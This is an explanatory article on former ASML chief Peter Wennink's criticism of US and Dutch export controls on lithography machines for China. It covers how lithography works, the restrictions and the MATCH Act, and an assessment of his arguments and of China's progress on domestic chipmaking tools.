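# Peter Wennink's criticism of export controls on chipmaking machines for China

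## Who is Peter Wennink, and which restrictions did he object to?

Peter Wennink is a Dutch business executive who ran ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines for the chip industry, from July 2013 until he retired on 24 April 2024. He had joined the company in 1999 as chief financial officer. ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and while Wennink ran it, the American and Dutch governments began to limit which of its products it could sell to China. He objected in office and has continued to since, mainly arguing that the limits would push China to build its own machines. He has also become a prominent voice on the Dutch economy. In December 2025 he delivered a report on the country's future prosperity at the cabinet's request, and in August 2026 he called Dutch budget policy "medieval", according to IO+'s *Wennink's criticism* (2026). *Ex-ASML-topman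 pleit voor importheffingen China* (Monterie, 2026) reports that he supports some trade barriers against China, namely European import quotas or tariffs if Chinese overcapacity sends a flood of cheap goods to Europe.

### How a lithography machine prints a chip

Chipmakers build a chip layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. A lithography machine then uses light to project the layer's pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto the resist, with optics that shrink the image to a quarter of its size. The machine exposes the whole wafer, one small field at a time. A chemical bath washes away part of the resist, etch tools cut the pattern into the material beneath, deposition tools add a new thin film, and the cycle starts again.

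The wavelength of the light largely determines how fine the pattern can be. Engineers use the formula R = k₁ × λ / NA. R is the half-pitch, or half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure.

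Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, whereas a lens in air cannot exceed 1. With these values, the formula gives a limit of about 36 nanometres, and ASML specifies 38 for its immersion machines. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with a smaller aperture of 0.33 the limit drops to about 10 nanometres. ASML's standard EUV machines print 13. The engineering is much harder because air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. It generates the light by firing a laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

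A chipmaker without EUV can still get below the 38-nanometre limit through multi-patterning. One way is to print every second line of a dense pattern, etch those lines, coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps. Another is to print a set of lines, deposit a thin film on their sides and then remove the lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. A single immersion exposure can place lines about 76 nanometres apart. Doubling the number of lines halves that spacing to 38 nanometres, which is enough for the tightest wiring in 7-nanometre-class chips, where the lines are roughly 40 nanometres apart. The "7" is a trade name for a generation of chips, not a measurement. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, began producing its first 7-nanometre-class chips in 2018 with immersion machines and no EUV.

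Multi-patterning slows production and spoils more chips. Every extra pass occupies the lithography machine again and adds etching, deposition and cleaning steps, any of which can introduce defects. The passes also have to line up with one another to within a few nanometres at most. Engineers call this alignment error overlay, and a machine with low overlay is much better suited to multi-patterning. This is why the export rules that followed sort immersion machines by overlay, and why a ban on EUV alone could not stop China from making 7-nanometre-class chips.

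### The restrictions from 2019 to 2024

The first restriction was on EUV machines, and it was formally a Dutch decision. EUV machines are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on goods with both civilian and military uses, so ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export one. The government granted a licence in 2018 for a machine ordered by a Chinese customer, but did not renew it when it expired in 2019. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had lobbied the Dutch for months against the sale, and had given Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on the matter when he visited Washington in July 2019. The Dutch government never announced a ban, but it has not issued a licence since, and no EUV machine has gone to China.

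On 7 October 2022, the United States imposed new restrictions on its own. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, required licences for a range of chipmaking tools bound for China. It also barred American citizens and residents from supporting Chinese plants that made advanced memory or logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre class and below. The bureau justified the rules by saying that China used advanced chips in weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, in military planning and in human rights abuses. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rules. It could still ship immersion machines from the Netherlands, because they contained too little American technology for the rules to apply.

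That gap led to talks between the American, Dutch and Japanese governments, and on 8 March 2023 the Dutch foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that the Netherlands would extend its controls to immersion DUV. The government published the regulation on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. ASML now needed a Dutch licence to export the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and all later, more precise immersion models outside the European Union. The rule also covered some deposition tools, which mattered to another Dutch company, ASM International.

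Neither the letter nor the regulation singled out China. The letter gave three aims for Dutch policy, which were to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction, to prevent unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. When the regulation appeared, the government added that this equipment could make a key contribution to advanced military applications, and that the Netherlands bore a particular responsibility because of its leading position in the field. The official case rested mainly on security but openly included an industrial aim. Wennink came to doubt that security drove the policy.

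The United States soon went further than the Dutch rule, which covered machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to machines with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres if they had any American content and were bound for a Chinese plant making advanced chips. The bureau thereby claimed authority over two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which were built in the Netherlands and which Dutch law did not restrict.

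The next restriction applied to machines that ASML had already agreed to deliver. The Dutch government had licensed the company to keep shipping some newer models to China until the end of 2023. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked for the early halt.

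In the spring of 2024, during Wennink's last weeks in the job, the dispute shifted from selling machines to servicing them. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, travelled to the Netherlands in April to press the government and ASML to stop servicing certain machines that Chinese chipmakers already owned. The Dutch did not agree to a general ban and kept deciding licences case by case.

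On 6 September 2024 Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor as trade minister, announced that the Netherlands would license the 1970i and 1980i itself from the following day. She cited security risks that had grown with advances in technology. ASML said the change would bring the two licensing systems into line and would not affect its financial outlook. The change mainly transferred licensing of these machines from the US government to the Dutch government. That was much of its purpose, because the United States had been regulating the Netherlands' largest technology company.

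### The MATCH Act

Since then, some Chinese buyers, mainly plants that make older kinds of chips, have still been able to buy immersion machines. A bill now before the US Congress would largely end that. The House version, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), dates from 2 April 2026 and has sponsors from both parties. A Senate version followed that month. The bill's stated reasons are that artificial intelligence is changing the military balance of power and that adversaries are exploiting gaps in the current controls.

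The House text would impose two layers of control. Under the first, the United States and its allies would refuse to export immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", and several kinds of etch and deposition tools to all of China and a few other states. Existing foreign-owned plants in China would be exempt. The second layer would cover any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, and any facility belonging to Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or Chinese toolmakers. For these facilities, the bill would also block nearly all other chipmaking equipment and servicing, which it defines broadly to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

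Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt the same controls. American officials could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps. After that, the United States would itself apply the controls to any machine containing controlled American content or a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every ASML machine would meet one of those tests. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the resulting controls as permanent, so that no president could bargain them away. That overstates the permanence of the House text as introduced, which would expire after five years.

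The bill could have its greatest effect on servicing. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are already barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are not. The bill's supporters consider this both unfair and dangerous. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate tools and replace parts. Some experts cited by the newsletter ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the field engineers are Chinese and could change employers, and a Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacement lasers. Finding parts looks harder than finding engineers, and China would have no obvious substitute for ASML's machines if they failed.

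ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators have softened the clause, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The House text already required a licence but instructed officials to refuse every application, so the change is presumably that they could now approve some. Faisal's report comes from a small outlet, and the final wording of the clause could differ.

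As of 5 December 2026 the bill is close to becoming law, but both chambers of Congress must still vote on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a measure to it can help that measure pass when it might stall alone. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed and says the text of the package is due within days.

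The Dutch government has fought the bill since the spring. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June, the second such trip by Dutch ministers in a short time, and was mainly irritated afterwards, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable". The government wants to keep deciding case by case, and according to IO+ it also fears that the bill would speed up China's own chip development, as Wennink had warned earlier. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. Sjoerdsma added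 that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass.

Four days later he took the matter to a meeting of EU trade ministers, where Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of reporting by Politico, quotes the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said that European controls worked and had no leaks, a claim that the bill's sponsors plainly reject. Germany has its own stake, since the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf supply ASML. On the same day, Wennink said that European politicians should have protected ASML better from American interference, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026).

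## What was Wennink's case against the controls?

Wennink's complaint about Europe is the latest part of a case he has made since at least 2021. He has also argued that the controls would drive China to build its own machines, that Western companies would lose sales and jobs, and that the controls treated ASML worse than American firms and were based on ideology. He made most of these points in interviews, a sentence or two at a time, so his reasoning has to be pieced together.

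### Self-sufficiency

In April 2021, when EUV machines were the only ASML products that China could not buy, Wennink told the news outlet Politico that export controls would force China to seek technological independence. He said that in 15 years, or by about 2036, China would be able to make everything itself and European suppliers would lose the Chinese market, as Cerulus reported in *Chipmaker CEO says Washington's anti-China tech blockade is a bad idea* (2021).

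He explained his reasoning more fully to Bloomberg on 25 January 2023, in an interview carried by The Edge Malaysia. He said Chinese chipmakers "have to compete" with global rivals, so they want to buy foreign machines, but will develop their own if they cannot get them. He said this would take time but they would eventually succeed, because "the laws of physics in China are the same as here". He added that more pressure would make them work harder at it.

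Wennink did not state what may be the most important step in his argument. A new toolmaker needs chipmakers who will run its machines in real production and report what goes wrong. While ASML can sell freely, a Chinese chipmaker has little reason to risk its output on an inferior local machine. A ban removes the better option, so the chipmaker has to turn to the local toolmaker.

Wennink mixed the claim that China will eventually succeed in building advanced machines with the claim that export controls make it succeed sooner. His remark about physics supports only the first claim. Someone who accepts it can still favour controls, since a delay of ten or fifteen years might be worth having. The controls would be self-defeating only if they sped China up, and Wennink's main support for that claim was his observation that pressure makes people work harder.

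His forecast does not show whether the controls sped up China's progress, because he did not say how long China would take without them. If China makes all its own machines in 2036, the controls might have made that happen sooner, or they might have delayed it if Chinese engineers could have learned faster with ASML's best machines in their own plants.

China had already set out to replace foreign suppliers before anyone stopped an ASML shipment. *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling*, a fact sheet from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, traces the effort to guidelines that Beijing issued in 2014. They called for a chip industry that was Chinese at every stage and for domestic firms to hold at least 70 per cent of the home market by 2025. The Made in China 2025 plan followed a year later, and a 2017 revision raised its target for domestic production to 80 per cent of demand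 by 2030. These percentages refer to chips, which a Chinese plant can make on foreign machines, but the 2014 call for a Chinese industry at every stage plainly went further. It is therefore too strong to say that the controls forced China into this policy.

The controls could still have changed how Chinese companies behaved. The full study behind the fact sheet, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in 2021, describes how Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision turned away from American chips once Washington restricted sales to them. Rhodium Group, the research firm that worked on the study, expected that a break with American suppliers would further motivate China to become self-sufficient. This supports Wennink on the direction of the effect but doesn't show how large it is. Huawei and Hikvision could also turn partly to suppliers in other countries. But only ASML sells EUV machines,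 so a Chinese chipmaker that wants one has to wait for a Chinese firm to build it.

Wennink returned to the theme on the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur on 4 September 2023, days after Huawei had released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre-class chip from SMIC. He said China had 1.4 billion people, many of them highly intelligent, who were finding solutions that Western companies had not yet considered. Liang and Lin cited the phone as an example in *ASML CEO warns against 'compelling China to be innovative'*. It only partly supports his argument, because SMIC made the chip on ASML's immersion machines. The phone showed how much Chinese engineers could do with foreign equipment, but gave little evidence of whether they could replace it.

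Wennink's warning about a lost market is strongest for the machines that ASML is still allowed to sell to China. A ban on selling a machine there loses that sale at once, whatever Chinese toolmakers do later. But if the ban on advanced models leads to a Chinese lithography industry, that industry will probably start with older types of machine and take business that the controls had left to ASML.

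### Lost sales and jobs

At an online industry event in April 2021, Wennink said the United States would probably lose $80 billion to $100 billion in sales and 125,000 jobs if American chip business with China were cut off completely. According to Bloomberg's *US-China tech war*, he was citing US Commerce Department estimates.

The figures more likely came from the US Chamber of Commerce, which is not part of the government. Its study had appeared two months earlier, and Caixin Global (2021) reported the study's headline range as $54 billion to $124 billion in lost output. The figures in the Chamber's fact sheet are even closer to Wennink's. The Chamber estimates that the industry would lose $83 billion a year in revenue and 124,000 jobs if American chip sales to China fell to zero. Either Wennink or Bloomberg may have confused the two similar names. Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, gave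 the same range for sales from what appears to be the same event, but only 25,000 jobs, which is probably a mishearing.

The $83 billion originally comes from *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020). Varas and Varadarajan work for Boston Consulting Group, and the American chip industry's trade association commissioned their study. They modelled two cases, starting from the American industry's 2018 revenue of $226 billion. Revenue would fall to $190 billion if Washington kept the restrictions then in force, and to $143 billion, a drop of $83 billion, if it banned all chip sales to Chinese customers. They expected the industry itself to shed 15,000 to 40,000 jobs. The Chamber's job figure is several times higher, presumably because it also counts jobs at suppliers.

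So Wennink's numbers apply to a complete halt in the sale of American chips, which no government had proposed, and not to a limit on selling Dutch machines. Limiting machine sales may even increase American chip sales, because if China cannot make advanced chips, it has more reason to buy them from American companies, as long as Washington allows it.

The figure has held up fairly well as an estimate of a complete break. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) put the loss to American firms at about $77 billion in the first year, with more than 80,000 fewer jobs in the industry. It estimated that South Korean firms would gain $21 billion of the lost business, firms in the European Union $15 billion, and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. Wennink had said that "non-Chinese economies" would lose a lot of jobs and income if China were closed off. In ITIF's model, the United States bears nearly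 all of those losses and its allies profit. The allies would lose that advantage if they joined the ban, as Washington has been asking them to do.

According to Computable, Wennink also argued that lost sales would stop innovation, because 20 to 30 cents of every euro in revenue goes into research and development. The models predict large cuts, but not a complete stop. Varas and Varadarajan expected American research spending to fall by 30 to 60 per cent after a full break, and ITIF expects 24 per cent. Such cuts would still matter in an industry that depends on developing new products.

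In January 2023, when Washington and The Hague were close to a deal, Wennink raised the supply of ordinary chips as a concern. Presenting ASML's annual results, he said that Chinese plants made 15 to 25 per cent of the world's chips and that Europe would need about five years to replace them, according to Innovation Origins. This was a reasonable objection to a ban on all immersion machines, but it applied much less to the Dutch rule that followed, which did not cover the older models.

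The controls have affected toolmakers unevenly so far. China's share of revenue at the American firm Lam Research fell from 40 to 31 per cent in the year to the end of 2024 (Fortune, 2025), but its share at ASML rose. Wennink put China at 15 per cent of ASML's sales in 2022. *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* (Sterling, 2025) reports that by 2024 the figure was 36 per cent, or around €10 billion, and China had become ASML's largest market. Chinese plants were presumably buying ahead of further restrictions, so the boom may not last, but the loss Wennink feared did not appear in ASML's accounts in the first years of the controls.

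### A double standard

Wennink gave an angry interview to the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2022, two months after the United States imposed its own rules and while it was pressing the Dutch to follow. "ASML has already sacrificed," he said, as translated in Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022). EUV machines brought in half of the company's revenue, but it could not sell them to China.

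Wennink objected that American chip companies could sell Chinese customers chips that TSMC and others had made with EUV machines, while ASML could not sell those customers the machines. "American chip manufacturers have no problem with China as a customer," he remarked. He also accused American toolmakers of profiting from the EUV ban. Van Gerven explains in *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question* that, without EUV, SMIC had to rely on multi-patterning, which uses etching and deposition tools supplied mainly by American firms. Wennink pointed out that the American toolmakers earned 25 to 30 per cent of their revenue in China, compared with 15 per cent at ASML.

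Wennink's accusation about chips was already partly out of date. According to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, the American rules of October 2022 barred American companies from exporting advanced chips to China, as well as the tools for making them. The chip ban covered the most powerful processors for AI and supercomputers, but not ordinary phone and computer processors, many of which chipmakers produce with EUV. Wennink was therefore right about a large part of the trade, but not about the chips that worried Washington most.

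A government that wants to keep China dependent could sell it chips and refuse it machines without contradicting itself. A chip supplies a fixed amount of computing power, so the buyer has to come back for more, whereas a lithography machine can make chips for decades, and its owner no longer needs a foreign chip seller. This policy is harder to defend if the worry is military AI, because then the chips themselves are the danger. ASML made this point again in 2025, noting that China could buy advanced chips from the American company Nvidia to the extent that Washington allowed it.

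Wennink was right about the toolmakers' technology. Sanne van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center, argues that SMIC made the Huawei chip with older ASML machines and highly advanced American etching technology, and that the press covered only the Dutch part. In *ASML deserved better*, she adds that Dutch companies had urged Washington in 2022 to control advanced etching technology too. The rules issued that October did restrict American tools for advanced Chinese plants. Any gains American suppliers made from the EUV ban therefore came mostly between 2019 and 2022. After that, they could sell freely only to Chinese plants making older kinds of chips.

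His percentages don't show that American firms gained from the EUV ban. If EUV machines made up half of ASML's revenue and none of them went to China, then the 15 per cent that came from China came entirely from the other half. China's share of that half was about 30 per cent, much the same as at the American firms. The gap that Wennink complained of therefore reflects what ASML lost through the ban.

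In the same interview, Wennink said Chinese customers had told ASML that China was changing its plans and would make more chips with older production technology, according to Bloomberg's *ASML's CEO pushes back on further export restrictions to China*. This suggests that, at least in 2022, the controls were holding China back roughly as Washington intended, which fits poorly with his forecast.

### Ideology or security

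In July 2024, less than three months after he retired, Wennink told the Dutch radio station BNR that the arguments over chips and China were based on ideology, not on facts, numbers or data. He expected them to go on for decades, as Sterling reported in *Former ASML CEO says US-China chip fight will continue* (2024).

In the NRC interview, he had given a more specific reason for doubting the security case. He said that chips for purely military use are usually based on technology that is 10 to 15 years old, and that China could still buy the machines to make them. This is a fair point about tanks and missiles, since the controls leave their chips largely unaffected. But the American government was also worried about newer uses, above all AI, which do need advanced chips. Varas and Varadarajan, whose model underlies Wennink's figure for lost sales, listed AI and autonomous systems among the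 American defence priorities that rely on advanced semiconductors.

The Dutch government has its own concerns. The foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur (2025) in writing that deliveries to the Chinese defence industry are undesirable for several reasons. The Dutch intelligence services consider China the greatest threat to the country's economy and research. China also has military ties with Russia, and Chinese firms supply goods to Russian arms makers.

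Nieuwsuur was then investigating whether ASML itself had sold to such customers, and it broadcast its findings on 9 December 2025. It reported that in 2024 ASML had supplied a part for chip machines to an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that develops military technology. The institute says it houses China's only national laboratory for military chips. Techzine lists further customers from the investigation. The Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, which works on sensors that could be used to detect submarines, received a DUV machine on 5 February 2024, when Wennink was still chief executive. Three chipmakers also bought from ASML. One belongs to another state military-industrial group, and the US government links the other two to supplies for the Chinese armed forces.

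ASML answered in writing before the broadcast but would not discuss customers. It said the items on the list Nieuwsuur had shown it were older, generic parts that needed no licence, and that the machines it sold to China were old technology that could not make the most advanced chips. It also said a supplier could not judge which Chinese chipmaker ought to fall under export controls, because national security was a matter for governments. When the journalists asked again whether ASML felt responsible for deliveries that might strengthen China's armed forces, the company replied that the Dutch government decides what it may export.

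That answer was legally sound, because Dutch rules in principle let companies export any product that is not on a control list, even to a Chinese defence firm. Exporters also have no duty to report a suspected military use unless it involves weapons of mass destruction, because the EU's arms embargo on China is only a political declaration from 1989. The foreign ministry told Nieuwsuur that many companies report such suspicions anyway. It also said that some parts need no licence because they are so widely available that controlling them would achieve little.

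Van der Lugt called the investigation "recklessly thin", and it did leave large gaps. Nieuwsuur could not establish which model of DUV machine the quantum academy had received, whether that sale needed a licence, or what the chipmakers' customers did with the chips. Nobody has shown that a particular weapon contains a chip made on one of these machines. Still, the findings count against Wennink's charge that governments judged without facts, because organisations tied to the Chinese military do appear to buy ASML's products. ASML's own reply also weakens the charge. If a supplier cannot judge which customers are a danger, its former chief executive is poorly placed to say that governments lacked facts. He may have meant that nobody had properly weighed the costs of the controls against their benefits, which would be a better criticism, but he did not say that on the radio.

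Wennink told BNR that his loyalty was to ASML's shareholders, staff, customers and suppliers, though people in Washington may have thought him a friend of China. He said the company had obligations in China because it had had customers and staff there for 30 years. *Klem tussen Amerika en China*, an interview with a co-author of a book on ASML on the Dutch podcast Betrouwbare Bronnen, describes Wennink's priorities as guarding the company's monopoly, earning enough to pay for the next generation of machines, and keeping politicians at a distance.

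His job gave him good reason to oppose any limit on sales, which explains his position but doesn't show whether he was right. This interest matters most where his word is the only evidence, as with the 15-year forecast. He did not always argue in ASML's favour. In January 2023 he admitted that governments' rush to build their own chip industries was on balance good for the company, since duplicate factories need duplicate machines, and called that view "a bit selfish", according to *Pivotal chipmaking player ASML is about to help the U.S. stymie Chinese* (Meyer, 2023).

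Wennink opposed refusing to sell to China, but he wanted Europe to be tough on it in other ways. In the Politico interview he called for toughness on intellectual property and for fair trade conditions. He told BNR that he had complained to senior Chinese politicians when he felt China was not respecting ASML's intellectual property.

### Europe's failure to protect ASML

Wennink also criticised Europe in the podcast De Atlantische Blik, which the Dutch press covered on 30 November 2026. He said the United States had recognised ASML's strategic importance some ten years earlier, during Donald Trump's first term, before the Netherlands or the rest of Europe did. He thought Europe should have used far more of its political weight. According to Nieuws.nl, he said Europe could have told others that ASML was European and that they should keep their hands off.

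This complaint is about who makes the decision, and it would hold even if the controls were wise. A European government could agree with Wennink here and still refuse to sell China any machines. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) took a similar view two years earlier, treating the American pressure as a problem for Europe as a whole that the Netherlands should not have to face alone.

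When Washington claimed authority over two older ASML models in October 2023, IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* pointed to the Anti-Coercion Instrument as a possible defence for Europe. This law allows the EU to answer economic pressure from another country with its own trade measures. The Dutch government instead took over the licensing of the two models a year later.

A firmer line would have carried risks for ASML. Wennink described its machines as a product of German, Belgian, Swedish, French and English technology, but they also depend on American technology. The light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, and without them ASML could not build an EUV machine for anyone. Europe has strong leverage too, since Intel and TSMC's plants in Arizona cannot make the most advanced chips without ASML. To use it, Europe would have had to threaten to withhold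 machines from American plants. Wennink seemed to rule that out when he said that Europe did not need to use ASML against anyone.

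## Has China built its own machines, as he warned, and did the controls cause it?

Wennink forecast that China would make everything itself by about 2036. With ten years left, Chinese firms are strong in etch and deposition tools, have just started building immersion DUV machines in single-digit numbers, and have an EUV prototype that has not made a working chip. There is no public evidence that any Chinese chipmaker produces advanced chips on Chinese lithography machines.

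### SMIC's chip for the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on 29 August 2023, three days before the Dutch controls on immersion machines took effect. SMIC made the phone's 7-nanometre-class processor on ASML's immersion machines, but it had already made a simpler chip of that class. In 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found the earlier chip in a bitcoin-mining computer that had been on sale since 2021. Neither the American rules of October 2022 nor the Dutch rule of 2023 can therefore have caused SMIC to develop the basic process.

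Earlier American measures probably did matter. In 2020 Washington stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips, and Huawei needed another manufacturer. The last flagship processor TSMC made for Huawei was a 5-nanometre-class chip produced with EUV, and the chip in Huawei's 2023 phone was one generation behind it. Huawei clearly turned to a domestic supplier because it was cut off from a foreign one, though it had lost access to chips rather than chipmaking machines.

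### Etch and deposition tools

Chinese toolmakers are much further along here than in lithography. The two largest are Naura, which sells many kinds of equipment, and AMEC, which specialises in etching. In 2015 the US Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for one class of etching machine after concluding that China already had a comparable product.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that China's toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etch and deposition. This shows little, because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment. A comparison with Lam Research or Applied Materials would tell us more.

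Etching is also an easier business to enter. An etch tool is essentially a vacuum chamber in which a reactive gas removes material, and a chipmaker can try a new supplier on one easy step before trusting it with harder ones. A lithography machine needs a light source, lenses and a moving wafer stage that work together to within nanometres, and a fault in any of them can spoil the layer.

### Immersion DUV machines

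In July 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. A Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography firm, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei. The first buyers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT.

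Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's competing models. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a handful of tools does not prove high-volume production, which depends on overlay, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. The machines also contain some critical Japanese parts, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The article takes its title from a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, which expected commercial-scale Chinese production in the mid-2030s. Five machines a year is hardly commercial scale, though the article treats the July news as an embarrassment for the forecasters.

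ASML's *Form 6-K* (2026), its annual results filing, lists 279 DUV machines sold in 2025, of which 47 per cent, or about 131, were immersion models. The company expected to ship about 130 in 2026. At a constant five a year, China would need 26 years to build as many immersion machines as ASML ships in one. If its output instead doubled every year, its total would pass 130 in the fifth year (5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 = 155).

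ASML, too, planned to raise its capacity, by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). If both increases applied to immersion machines, ASML's capacity would rise from 130 a year to about 220. The table starts from five Chinese machines in 2026 and shows when China would reach each level.

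| Growth in Chinese output | Total built reaches 130 | Yearly output reaches 130 | Yearly output reaches 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2051 | Never | Never |
| 50% a year | 2032 | 2035 | 2036 |
| 20 machines in 2027, then 50% a year | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 100% a year | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |

These dates are only arithmetic. Supplier delays have already held back output in 2026, and the table counts a slow, unreliable machine as equal to one of ASML's. But China could replace its imports well before it matched ASML's worldwide output. Chinese customers bought about €8 billion of ASML machines in 2025, presumably nearly all of them DUV, while ASML's total DUV sales were €12 billion. If China bought the same proportion of ASML's immersion machines, it took around 80.

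### The EUV prototype and the light source

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. According to its sources, former ASML engineers had helped reverse-engineer ASML's design, and some parts came from older ASML machines on the second-hand market. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

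A working chip is still a long way from mass production. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers did not start mass production with EUV until 2018. China may be quicker because it is copying a design that works, but it has to replace the mirrors from Zeiss, which no other company makes to the same standard.

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots in a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, showed a prototype EUV light source. It delivers a little over 15 watts, and 90 per cent of its components are Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company expects to bring it to market in three to five years. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

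ASML's current standard EUV machines have sources of roughly 500 watts, more than 30 times as powerful as Langdao Silex's 15-watt source. Each patch of resist needs a fixed dose of light, so a weaker source means a longer exposure. ASML's machine can process about 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds. If around ten of those seconds go on exposure, a 15-watt source in the same machine would take more than five minutes per wafer, and output would fall to about 11 an hour. ASML's sources were about as weak in 2012, and it took until 2017 to reach 250 watts, the level chipmakers wanted for volume production. No public evidence links the Langdao Silex source to the Shenzhen prototype, which may have a stronger one.

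*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, which would be later than the date Wennink gave. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks China's announcements of progress may be partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and attract money. The message Ahn describes is close to Wennink's argument, so China's announcements are weak evidence for that argument.

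In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's senior executives that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, nor any part specially designed for one. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the company argued that a machine that is the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing could hardly be moved or run without ASML's knowledge.

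Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that they had indications that ASML had acted in bad faith, including by exporting EUV-related equipment, but declined to provide evidence. The Dutch foreign ministry responded that it enforces the restrictions "very strictly", according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026). Without evidence, the claim about a complete machine is hard to believe, but leaks of parts and knowledge are far more plausible. Reuters' account of the prototype describes both, and in 2018 an American court ruled that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen the company's secrets.

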